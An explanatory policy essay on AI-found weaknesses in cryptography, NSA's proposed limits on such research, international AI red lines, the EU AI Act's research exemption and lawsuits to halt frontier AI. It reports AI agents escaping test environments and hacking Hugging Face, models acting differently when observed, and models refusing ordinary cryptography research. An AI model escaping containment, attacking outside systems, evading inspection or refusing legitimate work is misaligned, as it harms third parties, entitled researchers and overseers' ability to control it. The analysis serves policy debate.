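The government first told the public about the discoveries on 2 December, when NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". NSA also advised the operators of classified and military systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

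Eight companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the advice the same day. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery but also saw no immediate threat, according to a report in The Register quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

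None of these announcements identified the affected methods. NSA's accompanying guidance told operators to find and remove several common ones, which NSA had never approved for national security systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the guidance did not say anyone had broken them. As a stopgap for systems that couldn't yet change, NSA suggested larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with a 3,072-bit key.

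Outsiders immediately began to guess which algorithms were affected. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, collected their theories in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). The head of Cloudflare, an internet company that had received a private briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. A programmer who maintains a widely used encryption library tried to infer the answer from the methods listed in NSA's guidance. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the guidance. NIST issued a short statement late on 3 December that did not name any affected algorithm.

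Soviet physicists learned something when American papers on fission stopped appearing in the early 1940s. The NSA's list of methods to remove may have given foreign code-breakers similar help, whether or not the guesses were right. But the agency could hardly have told people to replace their encryption without indicating which encryption to replace. A warning that applied equally to every method would have been safer to publish but much less useful.

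Incomplete information also caused harm. The price of Bitcoin, whose owners rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, fell sharply after the announcement. Replacing encryption in a hurry can take important systems offline, and Soghoian fears a rushed global upgrade without the years of planning and testing that companies put into fixing software that could not handle the year 2000.

### What the companies are withholding

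In the joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those used only by their own staff, from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies planned to finish changing their own encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

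The statement does not identify the affected methods either. It also includes no zero-knowledge proof like the one Google's team published in March to show that it had a better quantum attack, so for now people have to trust two companies and an intelligence agency. Such a proof would let outsiders check the claim, but they would probably need to know which kind of encryption the attack concerns.

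That trust has some basis, since the companies have little to gain from inventing a flaw they must spend money to avoid, and British officials have confirmed that a discovery exists. But few people can check how serious it is. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and that anyone who spoke out would risk losing access to more information. The people best able to correct an official account that overstates or understates the danger therefore have a strong reason to keep quiet.

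### The rules under consideration

The two people who spoke to Reuters said that NSA had shown AI companies a set of proposed rules. Geo News describes three:

- People in the AI industry would need a US government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking.
- Companies would limit the ability of commercial users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms with AI.

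Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) calls them a directive, which goes further than the evidence. Its point that NSA's legal authority to impose such restrictions is unclear is better supported.

Employees of private companies often need clearances to work on secret government projects, but the government has rarely required clearances for theoretical science. The government would also need a legal basis for keeping the results secret. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls. Mathematics that a company develops with its own money does not obviously qualify, though it might if the work became a joint project with NSA.

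A compulsory rule against publishing could revive the constitutional argument in Bernstein's case. A private agreement might never reach a court, because the companies entitled to challenge it would have consented to it. A company that needs the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse one. VandeHei reports, again without named sources, that NSA already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

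These proposals go further than the 1981 system because a clearance requirement would determine who could do the research in the first place. The Public Cryptography Study Group wanted NSA to see papers before publication.

### Should the government decide?

In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work happens and who sees the results. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, quotes him in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and agrees, arguing that someone has to decide and the government is by far the best equipped.

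Altman also supports his conclusion by noting that designers of a new encryption method have to look for attacks on it, and those attacks may work on older methods too. A company therefore can't promise to do only defensive research. Somebody has to judge when the benefit to new systems is worth the danger to old ones, and the companies would be judging their own products.

But even if the government should control this research, it does not necessarily follow that NSA should. The agency protects American communications and also breaks into foreign ones. If it learns of a weakness first, it can use it for espionage as long as no one else knows about it. The same weakness may leave American hospitals and banks exposed to other spies who find it independently.

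The government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal flaws that its agencies discover, but Soghoian argues that it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He recalls the Heartbleed bug of 2014, a flaw in popular encryption software that let attackers read passwords and keys. Bloomberg, citing two unnamed sources, reported that NSA had known about the bug for at least two years and had used it. NSA denied this. Soghoian also asks whether NSA already knew about the weaknesses that the AI companies found in 2026. If it did, its silence deprived everyone else of years in which to prepare. He offers no evidence that NSA knew, and only people with access to classified information could say whether it did.

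If NSA were concerned only with espionage, as the most cynical theory holds, it would have had little reason to tell the world in December to replace weak encryption quickly. VandeHei writes that the warning came sooner than the companies expected. Even so, giving NSA a first look at findings would be easier to defend if NIST, which has no spying mission, received them at the same time and a fixed deadline applied for warning the people affected.

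Public control also depends on people knowing that a limit exists. Voters can punish a government for a bad export rule because they can read the rule. In 1976 the citizens of Cambridge, Massachusetts, questioned biologists about recombinant DNA in open meetings, and could do so without learning anything that would help a criminal. NSA could similarly publish the scope of a cryptography pause, its end date and the names of the officials responsible without revealing any weakness.

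### Careful disclosure or slower research?

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and winner of the 2012 Turing Award, wants fewer restrictions than Altman appears willing to accept. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and researchers. She thinks researchers should be careful when disclosing a discovery that threatens systems already in use, because people need time to assess it and protect themselves. But she opposes slowing the discoveries themselves, because decades of open attempts to break cryptography have made it strong.

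Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products and is named in her article. The company would benefit if customers remained confident in cryptography and researchers remained free to develop it. But her argument does not depend on her word alone. For example, the discovery of an attack on HAWK before it became a standard saved people from installing a scheme weaker than they thought.

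Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, similarly argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026) that limiting researchers' ability to find vulnerabilities could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. This is plausible for the post-quantum standards that everyone is supposed to adopt. If AI can find a flaw in those, it is best to learn of it before banks and governments have spent billions switching to them.

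Whether a company can safely keep an unpublished discovery is a harder question. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Theft would do as much damage as publication, perhaps more, because the victims would not know about it. Goldwasser's distinction works only if discoverers can keep their work secret, and the flu dispute showed how difficult that becomes once many people have copies.

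Mowshowitz replies that the effort companies put into breaking codes was always tiny compared with what they put into their models. Stopping the cryptography research would leave thieves one fewer valuable file to steal, but they could still steal a model and use it to rediscover the attack. Better protection for the models would reduce both dangers, and the companies say they are already providing it.

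Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Besides attacking HAWK, Claude found a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Claude came up with the idea in about a week, but two researchers at Anthropic needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. The company expects checking to become a bottleneck as models produce more results. A rule that confined the results to a few cleared employees would leave fewer people to do the checking.

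On balance, Goldwasser's approach seems right for research on new standards and on schemes that nobody uses yet. A short pause is easier to justify for a search for ways to break the encryption that protects the whole internet, at least until the companies can show that their security can protect what they find.

### How long can a secret last?

Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He thinks American restrictions will fail because foreign AI companies are free to do the research that Americans may not.

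Governments have kept important mathematics secret, with mixed results. Clifford Cocks, a British intelligence mathematician, worked out the method now called RSA in 1973, and his agency did not reveal this until 1997. The secrecy achieved little, because academics had published the same idea by 1977. In the early 1970s, however, IBM researchers discovered a powerful general way to attack ciphers and kept it secret after talks with the NSA. Academics did not publish the method until 1990. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on IBM's cipher, confirmed in 1994 that IBM had known of it and kept quiet.

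IBM's secret lasted more than fifteen years partly because few people outside government studied ciphers in the 1970s. Many more do now, and they have AI to help them. Others matched the hidden quantum circuits that Google's team announced in March 2026 after only about two months. The attack on HAWK cost about one researcher's annual salary and required no special laboratory. Once several countries have models of similar ability, any of them could repeat such work.

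Soghoian is therefore probably right that a monopoly cannot last. His conclusion that restrictions will not protect national security does not follow, because a temporary lead may be enough if people use the time to replace their encryption. Mowshowitz, who makes this argument, disputes the claim that governments can't restrict mathematics and estimates that telling the three leading companies to stop could gain between a few months and a year or two.

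How much time it buys depends mainly on how far behind other developers are. One of the people who spoke to Reuters cited estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days. The investor Nic Carter, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the lag at six to nine months for Chinese models with published weights. Mowshowitz himself would guess about twelve. Counting from a pause in October 2026, Chinese developers would reach the October level at these times:

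| Estimated lag | Chinese models reach the American level of October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 90 days | January 2027 |
| 6 to 9 months | April to July 2027 |
| 12 months | October 2027 |

These dates are rough, since reaching the same general ability does not guarantee finding the same weakness, and the companies may have found theirs before October, but they still help in judging the pause. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to change their own encryption by the middle of 2027, which would be possible with a twelve-month lag but not a 90-day one. An executive order that President Trump signed in June gives federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until 2035 to finish everything, according to Matishak and Martin. Every estimate of the lag is far too short for that schedule. NIST has promised a faster timetable, and the value of the pause depends largely on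 how much sooner the work gets done.

Mowshowitz also describes the drawbacks of the pause. While the leading companies are not looking for weaknesses, defenders can't know in advance which encryption methods will fail or when, so it is harder to persuade a hospital or a power company to spend money on a replacement. Meanwhile the companies keep training better models for other purposes, and those models may get better at breaking encryption without anyone measuring it. If the companies then resume the research, they could find many weaknesses at once. He would accept these drawbacks if the consequences of a break were bad enough, but he thinks only slowing AI as a whole could delay the danger by much more than a year, and that broader proposal has its own difficulties.

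The companies could reduce some of the uncertainty by continuing to measure how well each new model breaks codes, without developing every promising lead into a working attack. The tests that Anthropic helped create in July might serve this purpose. But a model that does well on such a test has usually found at least part of an attack, so even testing would need tight security.

### University researchers lose their tools

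The proposed limit on commercial users may affect more people than the clearances. Paul Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, reported on 8 December in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) that AI models were refusing to help his colleagues with ordinary research. In some cases, the same models would readily have helped weeks earlier. While he was writing, Anthropic announced broad new restrictions on the use of its models for cryptography.

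Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate. But he fears that the restrictions could end independent research on codes, as NSA has sought to do at various times for half a century. The agency could win "without firing a shot", he writes, because private companies would enforce the restrictions. In 1981 NSA could only ask Davida and his colleagues for their papers, and they could refuse and carry on working. Researchers who depend on an AI model to keep up with their field are in a weaker position, because its owner can refuse them access overnight without giving a reason that a court could examine.

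His evidence so far consists of reports from colleagues, and the companies may narrow the restrictions once they have had time to design them properly. An overcautious filter could block a student who wants help understanding a published attack from the 1990s, because the student asks much the same questions as a criminal who wants to adapt it. American rules on dangerous viruses have had a similar problem with routine studies of tuberculosis.

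Managed access could let vetted academics use the full models, as the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science does for sensitive protein data. An independent body would be a better choice than NSA to run it. Cryptographers who had to ask the agency for access might hesitate to publish a weakness in a method it had promoted, or to criticise its policies.

### Researchers without American citizenship

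A clearance requirement would be hardest on foreigners, because the US government normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens. Under the rules described to Reuters, American AI companies, which employ experts from all over the world, would have to seek exemptions or reserve important research for American staff.

According to Geo News, one person told Reuters that the government might even classify some non-American cryptographers' own work, which they could then not legally read. Something similar happened in early 1987, when the US Army had a secrecy order placed on an American patent application from three Israeli mathematicians at the Weizmann Institute. They had already presented the invention at conferences in several countries. The order required them to destroy their material and report everyone who had seen it. The government withdrew it soon after they objected.

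A general licence like the one for quantum computing laboratories could let a trusted French or Indian researcher continue working while NSA kept a record of who had seen what. It would protect less well against spies than a clearance does, but clearances are not perfect either. If a company dismissed its foreign cryptographers, people who knew its secrets would be looking for jobs elsewhere.

The United States also depends on foreigners for the encryption it is trying to protect. Two Belgians designed AES, which the American government adopted as its standard in 2001 after an open international competition. Europeans did much of the work on the post-quantum methods that NSA now wants everyone to install. Governments and companies abroad are more likely to adopt those methods if their own experts can test them with the best available tools. If only Americans with security clearances could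 run those tests, a foreign bank might reasonably wonder whether NSA had found a weakness and kept it secret.

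## Calls for international AI red lines and the research exemption in EU law

The NSA reportedly discussed its cryptography rules in private with a few American companies. Since 2024, scientists and former politicians have called for a much broader agreement, in which governments around the world would publicly set limits on AI. Governments have often discussed the idea but agreed on very little. EU law bans some uses of AI but deliberately exempts most research.

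### The Beijing statement

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about the risks of advanced AI. They proposed five red lines. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be able to copy itself or make itself better unless people explicitly approve and take part
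- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Twenty-four people signed, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, also signed, as did leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI and some British government officials. The next day the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' *Scientists Call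 For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

Three of the five lines concern what a system can do, so a laboratory could cross them by building the system, even if nobody used it. This makes them limits on research as well as on products. Whereas Paul Berg's group had asked only for voluntary restraint in 1974, the scientists also wanted governments to register the largest training runs and developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines.

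In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The agents plainly attacked another company without human direction, but whether they crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks depends on whether the harm was "serious", and the statement gives no figure for that.

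At the fifth IDAIS meeting, in London in 2026, the scientists focused on more immediate dangers. They warned that within a year, people with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Their priorities included protecting critical infrastructure and strengthening the safeguards on advanced models. Most of these are defences that governments can build before agreeing on what to prohibit.

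### A call without a list

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 people issued the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make sure the lines were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". By mid-2026, more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations supported the campaign. Signatories include the gene-editing pioneer Jennifer Doudna, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

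OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security also signed. But the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the original statement, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

The call's organisers give examples of red lines, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons or on building systems that nobody can immediately shut down, but they endorse no specific lines and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This made the call easier to sign, but it also makes the signatures weaker evidence of agreement. Someone worried about autonomous weapons and someone worried about children's chatbots could both sign without accepting each other's line.

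The campaign later held six workshops in five countries, where participants kept raising the same six subjects:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
- cyberattacks
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety.

This suggests that people from different countries, or at least those who attend such workshops, have similar concerns, although it is much harder to agree on specific limits.

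The campaign's detailed plan is also more modest than its public request. The campaign hoped that by the end of 2026 either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing countries would launch them in a ministerial statement. Either step would only have started work on a treaty.

### What governments had done by December 2026

Neither step had happened by early December 2026, and governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. They have come closest to a shared red line on weapons. In 2024 the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. President Trump and President Xi extended the principle to major military decisions when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, but neither government explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of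 military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agreement limits only the two countries' military use of AI, not the systems companies may build.

Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two countries had also agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI-related incidents. The channel could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, and it does not require either side to give anything up.

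The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's 2026 debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The campaign wants an agreement with robust enforcement, which would be a form of global governance, so the American position leaves little room for it.

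UN officials have continued to call for international limits on AI. In September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). On 24 November, five weeks before the campaign's deadline, Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to agree on "common baselines" for the most advanced systems and common ways to check their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also repeated his call for countries to start negotiating a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons.

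The next day a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the draft dealt with the UN's role in discussing civilian AI and development, a much milder subject than prohibition. Russia had introduced it, and the United States and the EU objected. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural, so the vote exaggerates how far apart countries are on AI itself, though it still shows how hard it would be to pass anything stricter.

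G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Campaigners had listed the summit as an opportunity to agree on AI red lines, but a binding agreement there is very unlikely because the US government, which is hosting, opposes the idea.

### What makes a line enforceable

According to the 2025 World Economic Forum article, a red line should be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere. Its examples meet these criteria to different degrees. Rules against discrimination and defamation are hard to apply the same way everywhere because countries protect different groups and have different defamation laws. "No self-replication", which forbids an AI system to copy itself autonomously, meets the criteria better because few people anywhere would defend an AI system that spread without permission.

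The article also requires that compliance take real engineering. A developer would need to test and monitor the whole system, since a simple filter that blocks certain words in a model's answers should not be enough to satisfy the rule.

Governments can usually enforce limits on what people do with AI by punishing offenders afterwards, as they do with fraud. Fines are less useful if the harm is irreversible or is caused by a system that has escaped its owner's control. For such cases, the World Economic Forum suggests checks before release, such as a licence or a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use).

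In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed how to enforce AI red lines at the Athens Roundtable, a conference held in London that year. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises the discussion. The participants strongly agreed that someone independent of the industry should test models before release, though they did not all endorse the individual red lines discussed. Many feared that red lines would remain symbolic without a technical way to check compliance.

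Under one of their proposals, a government would decide how much risk was acceptable and license private inspectors to judge whether each model met that standard. A developer whose model failed could lose its licence to operate. Private firms already certify the safety of many ordinary products in this way. But if AI developers chose and paid their inspectors, the inspectors would have a reason to be lenient, so a regulator would probably have to assign them.

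The Future Society helps run the Global Call, so it has an interest in presenting red lines as workable, but its summary openly includes participants' doubts. They thought that governments and companies would claim national security exemptions, and that any limit on AI self-improvement would look arbitrary because the process is gradual and has already begun.

### Turning one line into a rule

"No autonomous self-replication" sounds like one of the easier lines to enforce. No government has adopted detailed rules for it, but a regulator might start with something like this:

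| Part of the rule | One possible version |
|---|---|
| Test | Put the model in a sealed computer network with a copy of its own weights and some money to spend, and see whether it can start a working copy on another machine |
| Limit | No working copies on unapproved machines in 300 trials |
| Inspector | A public institute or licensed certifier, with access before the company releases the model |
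| Consequence | No release until the model passes, and loss of the company's licence if it hides a failure |

The regulator would first have to decide whether the red line on self-copying concerns ability or behaviour. Under the Beijing statement, no system should be "able to" copy itself, so an inspector would tell the model to make a copy and help it try. The World Economic Forum says that systems must not copy themselves autonomously, so an inspector would watch whether the model did so without being asked. A model that could copy itself but never did so unprompted would fail only the first test.

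An ability test could also cover far more systems than its supporters want. AI agents in 2026 routinely copy files and start programs. Many might be able to copy themselves if they could access their own weights, and the main obstacle would be the developer's security. A company could then comply by guarding the weights better, without changing the model. This would be worthwhile, but it would offer no protection once the company published the weights or someone stole them.

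The number of trials matters too. Suppose a model copies itself in 1 per cent of attempts. The chance that 300 independent trials would miss this is:

0.99^300 ≈ 5 per cent

So 300 clean trials are fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. But a popular model may carry out millions of tasks a day, so a much lower rate could still produce many copies. The inspector would need about 3 million clean trials to show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million.

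Even that calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as it does in use. Participants at the Athens Roundtable warned that some advanced models already act differently when they detect that they are being observed. An inspector could make the test more realistic, but it would then be more dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had escaped from a testing environment.

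Human approval is no easier to define. Companies routinely let one AI agent start several others to share a large job. If an employee approves hundreds of such requests a day without reading them, every copy has permission even though nobody is really in control. The regulator would also have to decide whether only exact copies count. The Beijing statement covers new systems of "similar or greater abilities", and a model might train a smaller one that could do most of what it does.

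Finally, the inspector has to attempt the forbidden act, so the rule needs an exception for testing. Biologists rejected this approach for mirror bacteria because making the bacteria would create the danger. Testing an AI system in a sealed network is probably safer, since operators can disconnect the machines. The exception would still need its own containment rules and a limit on who could use it.

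### The bans in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, shows what legislators are willing to prohibit. Its bans took effect in February 2025, and a company that breaks them can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The original Act forbids eight practices:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm
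- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment
- predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
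- using biometric data, such as facial features, to infer someone's race, religion, political views or sexual orientation
- live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people.

None of the five Beijing lines is on this list. For dangers such as AI-assisted weapons and loss of control, the Act instead requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks. This requirement is closer to a capability threshold than to a red line. An official code of practice calls for developers to model these risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define those methods and that experts do not agree on what they are. Nobody can list most of the ways a general-purpose system might fail, as nuclear engineers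 can for a reactor, because people use such a system for almost anything.

In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to amend the Act. They added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. They left the exemptions for research in place.

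### Why most research falls outside the bans

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development on any AI system before its developer releases it or puts it into use. This pre-release exemption covers companies as well as universities, but not testing in real-world conditions.

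For example, a university team could build software that guesses pupils' emotions from their faces, train it on recordings of volunteers and publish the results. A school could not buy the software to monitor its classes. The team's legal position would be much less certain if it tested the software in a real classroom, because the study might still be purely scientific but the test would take place outside a laboratory. Data protection law and the university's ethics rules would apply throughout.

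According to the Act's preamble, legislators wanted to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects. The Act is largely a product safety law, and such laws normally begin to apply when a product reaches customers. The exemption also makes practical sense, because researchers studying how chatbots manipulate people, or how to detect those that do, may have to build a manipulative chatbot.

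This reasoning works well for most of the banned practices. Social scoring harms people when an authority uses the scores, so a scoring model used only in a laboratory does little damage. The reasoning is weaker for the dangers in the Beijing statement. A system that can break into other computers might do so during development, before any rule about products applies.

Some critics of the exemption fear that a company could label commercial work as science to avoid the rules for as long as possible. Others think the word "solely" gives too little protection to universities that work with companies, because a project may begin as pure research and later become a product. Both problems arise because the exemption depends on the researcher's purpose, which is harder to check than an embryo's age, the test used in limits on embryo research.

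The July 2026 escape raised a version of this problem. According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the EU's AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations, and legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied. The exclusion for real-world testing does not settle the matter, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody plans for an agent to escape from a sealed test into the real world.

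Despite the exemption, the European Commission can find out about the largest projects before release. A developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will use more than 10^25 operations in training. A narrow extension of this oversight, requiring basic containment for tests of dangerous abilities, would address the July incident better than removing the exemption, which would burden thousands of harmless projects.

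### Asking a court to stop development

On 12 November 2026, four American non-profit groups asked a court to impose a limit on AI that legislators had not. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. According to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, they want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

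The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows lawsuits over business practices that are unfair or that break another law. They object to five practices:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
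- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The groups argue that this conduct endangers public health, interferes with other people's property and amounts to a public nuisance. Private plaintiffs under this law must also show that they have lost money or property, so the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat.

Much of the case uses the companies' own statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent, and a warning in Anthropic's share offering documents that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements are good evidence that the companies knew about the danger, but they do not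 by themselves show that developing AI is illegal.

The claim about hacking looks the strongest, because breaking into computers is already a crime and the agents' victims are identifiable. The claims that would restrict research, those about self-improvement and human-level AI, look weaker because no law specifically forbids either. A judge might also hesitate to halt a whole industry when a narrower order could require better containment.

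When Bot Mutiny reviewed the case on 13 November, no company had filed a response and the court had not ruled. Even a complete victory would bind only the companies in the case, so foreign developers could continue.

A separate lawsuit may already have had some effect. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, and in September asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after the September filing and would not resume until it had added safeguards. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the pause, including its agents' attacks that summer. But lawsuits can also discourage companies from slowing down. In another case, customers accuse several AI companies of illegally agreeing to do so. Biologists did not have to worry that their 1974 moratorium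 might break competition law, because they were not rival businesses.

### Would rivals keep to an agreement?

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* answers doubts about enforcement by pointing to treaties that Cold War enemies signed. One of its examples, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975, is not very reassuring, because it has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 is a better model. It created an inspection body that has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

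AI is harder to inspect than a chemical store because a model's weights can fit on a few portable drives. Training a leading model is more visible because it requires large data centres. Participants at the Athens Roundtable suggested that companies supplying computing power keep records of the largest jobs and disclose them to regulators. They also wanted developers to make tamper-proof records of their training runs and safety limits before release.

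These methods would make cheating harder, at least for a few years. But participants warned that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. A reporting threshold that covers every dangerous model today could miss some later, just as a fixed number of qubits may become a poor guide to what a quantum computer can do.

Some governments may refuse to sign. The campaign notes that supporters of the 1997 treaty banning landmines went ahead without the largest military powers. That approach would achieve less for AI, because the leading developers are in the United States and China, and a treaty that neither country joined would not cover most of the dangerous work.

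The IDAIS scientists have a more practical answer, which is to let a company sell AI in participating countries only if its home government enforces the shared standards. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* repeats the idea. A developer that wanted European customers would then have a reason to support the rules at home. But the threat of exclusion would not influence a military laboratory or a company that kept its most powerful model for its own use. Some developers might also withdraw from strict markets, as participants in Athens feared.

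Supporters say that rival governments can at least agree on red lines, since no government benefits from a disaster. This argument is convincing for systems that nobody can control, but much less so for cyberattack tools. Governments want those tools for themselves, and each would gain from a ban that everyone else obeyed.

### Countries with different values

Countries also disagree about what AI should be allowed to do even when they trust one another. The EU restricts facial recognition and emotion detection because it regards them as threats to basic rights. In its AI plan, quoted in Transformer, the Trump administration complains of international codes of conduct that "promote cultural agendas that do not align with American values". Some participants in Athens doubted that the UN could write strong rules, because so many of its members are not democracies.

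Countries can tolerate these differences for many uses of AI, including social scoring, as they can for mitochondrial replacement. They need shared rules more for systems that could copy themselves abroad or help someone build a biological weapon, and governments' values differ less on those dangers.

The UN's attempt to ban human cloning shows that combining a widely accepted red line with a disputed one can prevent a treaty. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning to produce a baby, a practice hardly any government defended. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that the treaty also forbid cloning embryos for medical research, which Britain and several other countries allowed. The General Assembly eventually gave up on a treaty and in 2005 adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

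The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites that declaration as a success, but it is at least as useful as a warning. A treaty that covered only self-replication and help with weapons of mass destruction would disappoint campaigners who care most about surveillance or children's safety. But if they insist on including everything, they could lose the few red lines that rival governments might accept.

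## Limits on using AI to automate AI research

A ban on AI that improves itself may be the hardest to apply of all the red lines campaigners have proposed, because AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and help train new models. The Beijing statement of 2024 would allow this only with explicit human approval and help. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI, and it continued developing models.

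### Why some people want a limit

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion. If an AI system could design a better one, that system could design its own successor even faster, and so on. Critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet expect diminishing returns to prevent this.

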